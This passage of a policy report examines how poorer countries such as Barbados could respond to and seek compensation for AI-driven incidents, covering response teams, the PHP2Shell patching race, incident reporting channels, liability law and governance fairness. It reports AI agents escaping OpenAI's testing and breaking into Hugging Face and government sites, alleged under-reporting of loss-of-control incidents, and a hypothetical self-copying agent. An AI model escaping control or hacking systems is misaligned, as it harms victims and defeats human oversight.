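Few comparable figures exist for how much governments spend per person on incident response, but aid is small. The World Bank provided $250 million in financing and $20 million in grants for cyber resilience in 64 countries between 2013 and 2023. That averages about $420,000 per country per year, or a little over a cent per person in a country as populous as Ghana. The main American civilian cyber agency had a budget of about $3 billion in 2024, or roughly $9 per American. This comparison exaggerates the gap because poorer countries also spend their own money, but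 they would need to spend a great deal to close it.

Some of this aid seems to have been well spent. In Ghana, a group of three civil servants grew into an authority with more than 100 staff, and people have used its cybercrime contact point more than 50,000 times. Ghana rose from 86th to 43rd in the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity ranking between 2017 and 2021. Bangladesh's government team resolved 70% of reported incidents within two hours. Bhutan has fewer than a million people, which makes it the closest comparison with Barbados. Its team handled about 1,200 incidents between 2016 and 2023, or roughly three a week.

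These results come from the organisation that paid for the teams, and they mostly measure activity. Countries earn credit in the ranking for laws, institutions and training, which don't guarantee a quick recovery. The remaining 30% of incidents in Bangladesh could include the most damaging ones. Still, the results suggest that a poor country can build a working team within a few years, and three incidents a week gives a small team regular practice. It is unknown whether such a team could cope with an agent that tries hundreds of approaches in an hour.

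### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, two flaws in the web language PHP forced every country to repair the same software at once. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without a password. PHP's maintainers had known about an underlying memory problem since 2024 but left it alone because nobody had found a way to exploit it. Then the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks.

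According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. Over several months, the two got repairs to the biggest web hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October. This protected the largest number of websites without revealing the flaws to attackers, and there was no initial wave of mass break-ins. A small business in Barbados that rented its website from a large American host could be safe before anyone there had heard of the flaws, but a ministry that ran its own server had to wait for the announcement and then install the repair itself.

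Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A week later the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

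Defenders had meanwhile fixed only a minority of servers. The security company Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million that had run vulnerable versions and found that 33.5% had the repair by 27 October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S.* (2026). This left about 6.3 million. Another company, Censys, compared countries on the same date. 서 (2026), in *한국 PHP 보안패치율 세계 181위 '하위권'*, gives its figures:

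| Country or territory | Vulnerable PHP services fixed by 27 October |
|---|---|
| Germany | 31.6% |
| United Kingdom | 30.2% |
| United States | 23.6% |
| Japan | 22.1% |
| China | 4.5% |
| South Korea | 3.9% |
| Hong Kong | 2.3% |

A country's wealth seems a bad guide to how quickly it patches software. South Korea is rich and has plenty of engineers, yet it ranked 181st out of 233 countries and territories on patching speed, and many of the 180 that did better must be poorer.

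The age of the software matters much more. In Bitsight's sample, 68.6% of servers with a version that PHP still supports had the repair within a week, compared with 6.4% of those with an older version. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 4.4 million PHP services on the internet the day before the release, and about 79% of those with a known version ran one for which PHP would publish no repair. Some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number, so a scan may count a safe server as unsafe. Bitsight also saw faster updates where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers. Businesses in a poor country that use such companies could therefore get the repair quickly, while ministries that run their own ageing servers remained open to attack.

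Recovery from the cPanel attacks of spring 2026 depended mostly on a few large hosting companies. Attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, on a large scale, and on 30 April 44,000 compromised addresses were attacking others. By 3 May the number had fallen to 3,540 as the major hosting companies finished their repairs, according to webhosting.today (2026).

By December, Irei (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The number of known break-ins does look small compared with the level of alarm. South Korea had no reported break-ins by 27 October, even though it had fixed so little. But the flaws were hard to exploit, which gave defenders extra time they may not get with the next flaw. In November a related flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack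 Path*), so teams that had just finished patching had to patch again.

### Biological incidents

If someone used an AI model to design a disease, the first evidence would be sick people. A clinic would have to suspect something unusual, a laboratory would have to identify the pathogen, and health officials would have to trace patients' contacts. Closing the user's AI account would not help once the disease was spreading. Investigators would later want the developer's records to find out who had made the pathogen, but doctors could treat patients without them.

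Delay is harmful in an outbreak because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, a country that takes two weeks to confirm an outbreak faces about 11 times as many infections as it had at the start. For a bank that loses a fixed amount each hour, losses grow only in proportion to the delay.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, looked at AI and biosecurity in 141 countries of the global South. It found that about 38 of them (27%) had a national AI strategy, and that none of these strategies dealt with biosecurity. NTI recommends adding biosecurity to the strategies, screening orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't make dangerous sequences for people who might misuse them, and investing in public health.

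A country may be able to handle an outbreak even if its AI strategy doesn't mention disease. Senegal or Vietnam, for example, might have experienced epidemic teams and no AI strategy. NTI also found that governments in the global North had taken only first steps on the subject, and that many of their strategies don't mention it. NTI's findings are better evidence that officials who write AI policy rarely think about disease than that the 141 countries are unprepared for an outbreak. Of NTI's recommendations, investment in public health would probably do the most good, because clinics and laboratories are useful in any epidemic.

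Countries at least have a duty to warn one another about disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could be an international emergency. But a warning can hurt the country that gives it. South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and dozens of countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. A government that remembers this may hesitate to report the next outbreak.

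### Where AI incidents are reported

No similar worldwide duty exists for AI incidents. Several channels collect reports, but none was designed to warn a country like Barbados:

| Channel | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | How Barbados would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | If the Office or the developer told it |
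| OECD incidents monitor | News reports, which software collects | The public | By searching |
| MIT incident tracker | Reports in the public AI Incident Database, which MIT researchers classify | The public | By searching |
| US-China channel | The two governments | Each other | If one of them told it |
| FIRST | Response teams | Other member teams | Through a member team |

The European rules are the strongest because they are binding. Developers must report serious incidents involving their most capable models without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice gives them two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. Even two days would be too late to stop an instant payment. A report could still help the next victim, but the AI Office has no duty to send it to Barbados, and it is unclear whether a theft entirely outside the EU would have to be reported.

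The public databases are more useful for research than for emergencies. They depend largely on journalists or volunteers hearing about an incident. If the bank keeps quiet, the theft won't appear in either database, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that Barbados has few AI incidents.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into American power stations, for instance, Beijing could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Barbados would benefit if the two countries avoided a war, but it has no right to hear what they tell each other. Each government may also be reluctant to share details that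 would embarrass one of its companies.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that middle powers set up their own emergency contacts, perhaps through Switzerland, Singapore or Britain, in case talks between Washington and Beijing stall. The British think tank also wants the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes Kenya, to share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. Most poor countries aren't members, so somebody would have to agree to pass warnings on to them.

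At present, Barbados would most likely hear about a dangerous flaw in widely used software, because the maintainers have to publish the repair, but it would be much less likely to hear that a particular model had started breaking into banks. A simple improvement would be a list of official contacts in every country, whom developers would agree to alert whenever they found that someone had used their model against a target there. The list would cost very little, and it would also help officials report break-ins to developers, who would recognise the person calling.

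### Pooled teams and AI defenders

Small countries could share a response team. Suppose each of the 15 members of the Caribbean Community has three serious incidents a year, and each incident keeps one crew busy for a week. A crew serving only one country would be idle for 49 weeks a year. Three crews shared by all 15 would be enough about 99% of the time, provided the incidents were unrelated. The region already cooperates in this way after hurricanes, through a disaster agency based in Barbados.

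A flaw like PHP2Shell breaks that assumption, because every country would need help in the same week. The members would have to agree beforehand who would get help first, and a small island might reasonably fear that Jamaica or Trinidad would be put ahead of it. A shared team also needs permission to examine another country's bank records, and someone on site with the passwords and the authority to shut systems down. Pooling therefore works better for rare skills, such as analysing an agent's code, than for the first hours of an attack, so Barbados would still need a few people of its own.

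AI could do some of the work of the missing specialists. A model can monitor a bank's logs overnight and alert staff when a payment looks suspicious, which might have saved the bank in the example more than $1 million. It can also find flaws before attackers do. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that Calif had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to find one of the PHP flaws, and the fix was available to everyone.

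The best models for finding software flaws have mostly gone to defenders in rich countries, as with Project Glasswing, and once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch and install it. If AI doubles the number of patches released each month, a ministry with one engineer has twice as many to install. Software maintainers have the same problem. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more reports of flaws while its number of contributors stays about the same. For many poor countries, moving government websites to a host that installs patches automatically would probably do more good than access to the most capable model, although it would make them more dependent on that host.

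### Whether rich countries have more to restore

A break-in at a ministry without a response team might never come to light, so the known victims of attacks may underrepresent poor countries. In one PHP2Shell attack, the attackers got password data from a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). In another, a suspected Chinese group took over 25 servers, including some in an American government environment (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Some people think worries about poor countries are misplaced because rich countries run on computers and have far more to repair when they fail, and these cases support that view. But these targets also attract spies and have people watching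 them, which could help explain why they are among the known victims.

Poorer countries can lose as much data as richer ones. According to the World Bank, hackers used Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

A country with more to restore can still lose a smaller share of its output. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it, according to Chatham House. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million, less than 0.01% of the country's yearly output. The 2022 attack on Costa Rica disabled more than 20 agencies for up to two months and cost an estimated 2.4% of yearly output, or almost nine days' worth, according to *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging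 Markets*. Criminals targeted Costa Rica's government, while WannaCry spread indiscriminately, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from Britain's better means of recovery.

Costa Rica wasn't a poor country, but when an attack stopped its digital tax and customs systems, it couldn't restore them quickly. A country that collects most taxes on paper would have lost less, and one with a large response team would probably have recovered sooner. Such attacks may therefore be most dangerous for countries that put their payments and public services online before they can defend and repair them. Barbados could become one of these countries because it has a new instant-payment system and few engineers.

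## Who would pay for the damage

According to allAfrica, Mia Mottley agreed at the Bridgetown summit that a frontier developer should pay for the loss when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She was answering a question that also covered her proposed kill switch, and allAfrica quotes her explaining only the switch, so it is unclear who she thinks would order the payment or how the bank would collect it. Xinhua reports that the summit's call to action urges governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, which might prevent some damage but wouldn't compensate the victims.

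Who pays depends heavily on who was running the agent. If it escaped from a developer's own test, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer is the obvious party to sue. If a criminal was directing it, as in the earlier example of a bank that loses $1.2 million over a weekend, the developer can blame the criminal, who may never be found.

### Suing in Barbados

Courts in common-law countries such as Barbados can usually hear a claim against a foreign company when the damage happened locally. The bank would probably claim negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused the loss. The duty is doubtful because the bank and the developer may never have dealt with each other, and courts are often wary of claims for purely financial loss between strangers.

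Even if the bank won, it might not be able to collect. A Barbadian court can't seize property from a developer that has none in the country, so the bank would have to take its judgment to the United States, which has no treaty obliging its courts to enforce foreign judgments. California's courts do enforce them under state law if the foreign court was fair and had authority over the defendant. A developer would find it harder to dispute that authority if it sold subscriptions in Barbados. The California law doesn't cover fines, so a penalty from a Barbadian regulator would be even harder to collect.

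The oil company Chevron's dispute in Ecuador shows how long a defendant can resist. In 2013, Ecuador's highest court upheld an award of about $9.5 billion against Chevron for pollution in the Amazon. The company had no significant assets in Ecuador, and an American judge ruled in 2014 that lawyers for the villagers who sued had obtained the judgment by fraud. Attempts to collect in other countries failed too. A bank with an honestly won judgment would have a better chance, but the legal fees could easily exceed $1.2 million.

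### Suing in California

The bank could avoid the enforcement problem by suing in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It would still have to prove negligence, but a state law, AB 316, bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, or that something else caused the loss.

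It is getting harder for developers to say that they couldn't have foreseen such attacks. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of target, but it would be an awkward defence against a victim's claim, because a problem that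 every major lab has identified is foreseeable.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. He told the Associated Press that the owner would be responsible even without meaning any harm (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). The law in most common-law countries is stricter than his comparison suggests, because the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay even if the cage was locked. No court has yet applied that rule to AI agents.

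No court has ordered a developer to compensate a victim of a runaway agent. California is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A foreign bank harmed by an agent wouldn't receive the penalties. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an American non-profit, had already sued, but only for an order to stop the hacking. Its complaint lists Australian government websites among the agents' other targets, which is probably the closest real case to Mottley's example.

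Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Its chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full activity records. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). A small bank in Barbados would have far less bargaining power than Hugging Face, which much of the AI industry relies on.

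Evidence could be another obstacle. In his complaint, the attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. A foreign bank would have fewer investigators, but it could demand documents in an American lawsuit, and a federal law would let it ask American courts for evidence to use in a foreign case. It probably couldn't rely on a criminal investigation to uncover the facts, because the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes.

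The developer might also ask the judge to send the case to Barbados. Union Carbide made a similar request after gas from one of its plants killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984. An American court sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989, though India's government had asked for more than $3 billion. An AI developer would have a weaker argument for moving the case, since its engineers and most of its records would be in California, while the Bhopal plant and most of the witnesses were in India.

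If a criminal ran the agent, the claim would probably fail unless the developer had been clearly careless, for example by ignoring a warning about the account. Congress could make such claims easier or harder to win. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says AI labs are asking for exemptions from liability. He opposes these exemptions and calls liability "the best way to guarantee safety" (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). A broad exemption could leave foreign victims without a claim in the US, where they could most easily collect damages.

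### Liability caps in the terms of service

If a bank used the developer's agent itself, the developer's terms of service would usually cap what the bank could recover. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have set the limit at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is more, and business contracts often set it at a year's fees. If the bank paid $3,000 a month and the agent sent $1.2 million to the wrong accounts, a cap of a year's fees would limit the bank's claim to $36,000, or 3% of the loss.

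To get more, the bank would have to show that the cap was invalid. California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury, but a cap usually holds for ordinary carelessness. It would be better for Mottley to negotiate before buying, and make a higher cap a condition of sale along with the kill switch, at least for systems that handle payments. A developer might accept this if several Caribbean governments bought together.

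The cap generally binds only people who agreed to it, so a bank that had never been a customer could sue for the full loss.

### A claim by one government against another

Barbados could try to hold the US government responsible instead of the company. Under international law, a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. Barbados would have to prove that American officials knew or should have known about the danger, that they failed to take reasonable steps, and that those steps would have prevented the damage. California's lawsuit could support either side, because it helps to show both that the danger was known and that American authorities acted on it.

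Such a claim has a famous precedent. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it either, so Barbados would normally need either country's consent to bring a case against it there. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting rebels and mining its harbours, but the United States never paid.

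Governments also disagree about whether the duty to prevent harm is binding when private parties carry out cyberattacks. Even when the physical cause of harm is clear, governments may not bring a claim. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to restrictions on farming as far away as Wales, yet no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. A claim over AI would most likely fail before anyone examined the evidence, because no court would have the power to decide it.

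### Nuclear, space and climate models

Governments have agreed in advance who will pay for cross-border damage from other technologies. This section compares these arrangements using a hypothetical AI failure that costs $100 billion worldwide, the level at which Saeri and colleagues classed a financial loss as catastrophic.

#### Nuclear accidents

The Paris Convention of 1960 covers nuclear accidents mainly in western Europe. A reactor's operator has to pay for an accident even if nobody proves that it was careless, a rule known as strict liability. Victims claim against the operator alone, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator also has to pay if terrorists sabotage the reactor, so a similar rule for AI could make a developer pay when a criminal misused its model.

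In return, countries can cap the operator's liability, but they must require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sets out three layers of compensation, each with a minimum: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. These minimums total €1.5 billion, or about $1.7 billion, which would cover 1.7% of the $100 billion loss. If everyone received the same proportion, a country that had lost $500 million would get about $8.5 million.

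Since 2022 the convention has also covered damage in countries without reactors, even those that haven't joined it, although the public money is mainly for members. An AI treaty could copy this and automatically protect countries without frontier developers. The convention also sends most claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That is normally the country where the reactor stands, but for an AI failure it could be either the bank's country or the developer's.

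The United States has a larger pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each operator buys its own insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. This provides about $16 billion. Even that might be too little, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the ¥120 billion of cover Japan required for the plant. The operator could pay only because the government supplied the money.

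#### Falling satellites

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes the state that launched a satellite liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground, without proof of fault and without a cap. The victim's government can present the claim directly to the launching state, so nobody has to go through a foreign court first. If talks haven't settled the claim after a year, either government can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

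In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6 million of this, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada therefore recovered about a fifth of its costs, more than three years later, even though the satellite was known to be Soviet.

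An AI version of the space rule would make the United States liable for damage caused by American models and China liable for damage caused by Chinese ones. This would serve Barbados better than any lawsuit. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the space rule when launches were few and each could expect damage from the other's satellites. The United States and China might see some of the same advantage in an AI treaty, since each is exposed to the other's models, but they could owe far more.

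#### Climate damage

Countries agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change. It helps developing countries deal with disasters such as storms and slower changes such as rising seas. Nobody has to prove which country's emissions caused a particular storm. But rich countries insisted that the fund not involve liability or compensation, so contributions are voluntary and no victim has a right to be paid.

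By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million to the UN's climate loss and damage fund and had paid in much less. That October, Hurricane Melissa did about $8.8 billion of physical damage in Jamaica alone, roughly 11 times the total pledged. The fund set aside at least half of its first $250 million for small island states and the least developed countries. The United States had pledged $17.5 million but left the fund's board in 2025. An AI fund that depended on American goodwill could have the same problem.

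| Model | Who pays | Sum available or paid | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | Operator's insurer, then governments | About $1.7 billion at minimum | 1.7% |
| American nuclear pool | All reactor operators | About $16 billion | 16% |
| Space Liability Convention | The launching state | No cap; about US$2.5 million paid for Cosmos 954 | 0.0025% |
| Loss and damage fund | Governments, voluntarily | Under $800 million pledged | Less than 0.8% |

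The percentage for Cosmos 954 is tiny partly because the damage was small. The other three figures are more worrying because they measure how much money is available to cover losses that could be enormous.

### Tran's case for combining them

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that national liability rules are a poor fit for AI because people may train a model in one country, adapt it in another and do harm with it in a third. Tran, who is at the London School of Economics, thinks an effective system will probably need strict liability, a shared compensation fund, rules that direct claims to a particular company, and agreements to share risk between countries. The paper is a useful survey of these options, but it doesn't propose a specific institution, a cap or a list of contributors, so a government couldn't adopt it as a plan.

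Tran also looks at compensation for vaccine injuries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people in poorer countries for serious side effects without making them prove that a manufacturer had been careless. A levy of 10 cents per dose helped to pay for it. A small charge on each AI subscription, or on developers' sales of access to their models, could similarly help to finance an AI fund.

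But Tran argues that governments had good reason to support vaccines, which protect everyone, whereas AI companies work mostly for commercial gain. If taxpayers cover the companies' losses, shareholders keep the profits from risky models while the public pays for the accidents. Public money would be easier to defend if companies paid first and governments paid only once the companies' money ran out.

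Ciaran Martin used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he asks the labs to set out a realistic framework for legal accountability when AI agents act in cyberspace, instead of writing more letters that tell others what to do. That seems reasonable because the labs know best what their records can prove, but they shouldn't choose the cap on liability.

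### Objections to making developers pay

#### Causation is hard to prove

Under strict liability, the bank would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but it would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the loss. If the only evidence is a series of odd log-ins, any of several models could have caused the loss, or no model may have been involved.

Courts can shift some of this burden. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a causal link unless the company disproved it. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules. The EU's revised product liability law, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove claims over defective software. But only individuals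 can use it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a bank even in Europe.

A presumption seems fair when the developer has the relevant records and won't release them. It would be less fair if the developer had no records because the criminal ran a downloaded model.

#### Open-weight models have no operator to pay

The developer of a closed model resembles a reactor operator, but whoever runs an open-weight model may be anonymous or unable to pay. Lopez, who founded a group called the AI Rights Institute, raises an even harder case, in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills. No one has documented such an agent. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software, has launched a naming system that could help people trace agents to their owners, but criminals have good reason not to register.

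Making the original developer pay for every misuse would probably discourage companies from publishing open models, and countries without frontier developers would lose one of their best fallbacks. Tran points out that if whoever adapts the model has to pay instead, small companies in poorer countries may be unable to bear the cost. A start-up in Nairobi that retrained a Chinese model could go bankrupt while the victims got almost nothing.

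Car insurance has a more practical solution. In Britain, every motor insurer contributes to a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers could pay into a similar fund for victims who can't identify the operator of the AI that harmed them. Developers of closed models might object to paying for harm caused by their competitors' products, but their own agents can be hard to trace too.

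#### No insurer can cover a catastrophe

The largest losses would be the hardest to insure or compensate. Insurers can spread the cost of separate accidents, but a flaw in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers have begun to offer cover for losses from chatbot mistakes, which are much easier to price than a worldwide cyberattack. If AI killed a large share of humanity, no compensation scheme would be of much use.

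However, a fund far too small for a catastrophe can still be worth having. A levy of 1% on what the largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 would raise about $7.5 billion a year. Saving $100 billion at that rate would take 13 years, but one year's revenue could cover more than four losses the size of Costa Rica's from the 2022 ransomware attack.

The money also has to arrive quickly. Barbados and its neighbours already belong to a regional insurance facility that pays within 14 days of a hurricane if measures such as wind speed pass an agreed threshold, without waiting for the damage to be fully counted. Governments could buy similar cover for cyberattacks, with a payment due if, say, the national payment system stopped for more than 24 hours. People could then get money for food before anyone had identified the model involved, and the insurer could pursue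 the developer afterwards.

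## Are current agreements fair to countries without developers?

A Caribbean government can insure itself against a cyberattack, but it can't make a developer in California test a model, report a break-in or pay into a fund without an agreement that the developer or its government accepts. By late 2026 several agreements were in force or on offer. Those open to almost every country put no duties on developers. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on them, but it mainly protects people in the EU. None of these agreements would compensate a bank in Barbados for its losses.

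### Three standards of fairness

Some people who call such agreements unfair mean that countries have no voice in decisions that could harm them. Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister of the Bahamas, wants small island states included in global AI projects from the start, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Mia Mottley makes the same complaint about rules that affect small states. The United Nations reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, its technology envoy, thinks AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few".

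The principle is that whoever bears the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. It needs a limit, because a frontier model affects nearly everyone and 193 governments can't vote on every release. A reasonable test is whether a country could have changed the text of an agreement before it was final. An invitation to sign afterwards gives the country much less say.

Others care more about how benefits and burdens are shared. In the United Nations' *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, António Guterres warns of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The burdens are harder to compare because countries fear different things. Gordon LaForge writes in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024) that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning benefits they never get.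 A rule that slowed AI down could protect both groups and still cause developing countries to lose more of the benefits they had hoped for.

Mottley also defends redress, the standard that whoever causes harm should repair it or pay for it. Tran argues for strict liability and a shared compensation fund on the same basis.

An agreement can do well by one standard and badly by the others. If the United States and China privately agreed to test every new model for weapons knowledge and gave all governments the results, Malawi would benefit a good deal without having had any say. A vote of all 193 UN members could give Malawi a say but produce a text that places no obligations on any country.

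#### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law divides burdens according to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 and wrote into the UN climate convention. Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but countries that did more to cause the problem, or are better able to deal with it, should do more and start sooner.

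For AI, these two reasons for asking more of a country lead to very different bills. Suppose governments want $3 billion a year to help poorer countries test models and respond to incidents. They could divide the cost by share of computing power in the largest AI clusters, a rough measure of who creates the risk, or by share of world output, a rough measure of who can pay:

| | By computing power | By economic output |
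|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.25 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| China | $0.45 billion | about $0.5 billion |
| All other countries | $0.3 billion | about $1.7 billion |

The choice matters a great deal to Germany and Japan, which are rich but develop little frontier AI. It also matters to China, which counts as a developing country with lighter duties under the climate convention but would be one of the two countries with the most responsibility in AI.

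The climate talks also show how setting different obligations for different countries can fail. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it, partly because China and India had no targets. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 drew in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. An AI agreement that put most of the burden on two countries would need both to accept it, and it could easily lose one of them, as Kyoto lost the United States.

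### Who has taken part so far

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reported in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were outside the major discussions on governing AI. The figure comes from a UN advisory body's comparison, published in September 2024, of seven initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. The figure covers only a sample of initiatives and reflects membership more than two years ago.

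The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who co-led its work on safety, write that 170 countries attended. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

Guterres's figure of 111 countries new to the subject can't be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 of the UN's 193 members with any experience of it. But Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that 86 countries had signed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi that February. Either his figure leaves out meetings of that kind or it is slightly too high. Subtracting 111 from 118 also doesn't show that only seven countries are still left out, because the two counts use different definitions. Still, the Dialogue probably brought in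 dozens of governments that earlier meetings had missed.

Attendance is a poor measure of influence, though. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa, which have about a quarter of the world's people. Many of these documents apply only where they were issued, so the review doesn't show that Europe sets the rules for Africa. But LaForge points out that lawmakers elsewhere often copy them, including licensing or reporting schemes that may suit the EU better than Kenya.

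The lack of specialists described earlier also keeps most countries from taking a meaningful part in governing frontier models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

### How six arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Voice for non-developer countries | What binds developers | What non-developer countries receive | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China understandings | None | Nothing public | Perhaps a lower risk of war | None |
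| Norwegian-Finnish call | Two wrote it and 32 have signed | Nothing yet | Support for shared expertise and incident reports | None |
| Paris Call | France hosted it and others signed | Voluntary promises | Published test results and alerts, if signatories keep their word | A promise to clarify the law |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nearly every country | Nothing | Evidence and a place to talk | None |
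| EU AI Act | Full for EU members, none for others | Legal duties, with fines | Protection in the EU, side benefits elsewhere | Fines, but no compensation |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A few countries, including Kenya | Nothing | Test methods and some results | None |

#### The US-China understandings

The United States and China wrote the current agreements by themselves, and no other country can join. After their summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI, along with the incident channel described earlier. Their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

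Other countries have no say in the understandings. But the governments involved have authority over almost every frontier developer, so one firm promise between them could protect Kenya better than a long declaration by everyone else. An agreement to pass on warnings about dangerous models would put little burden on those governments and would greatly help countries that can't test models themselves.

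#### The Norwegian-Finnish call

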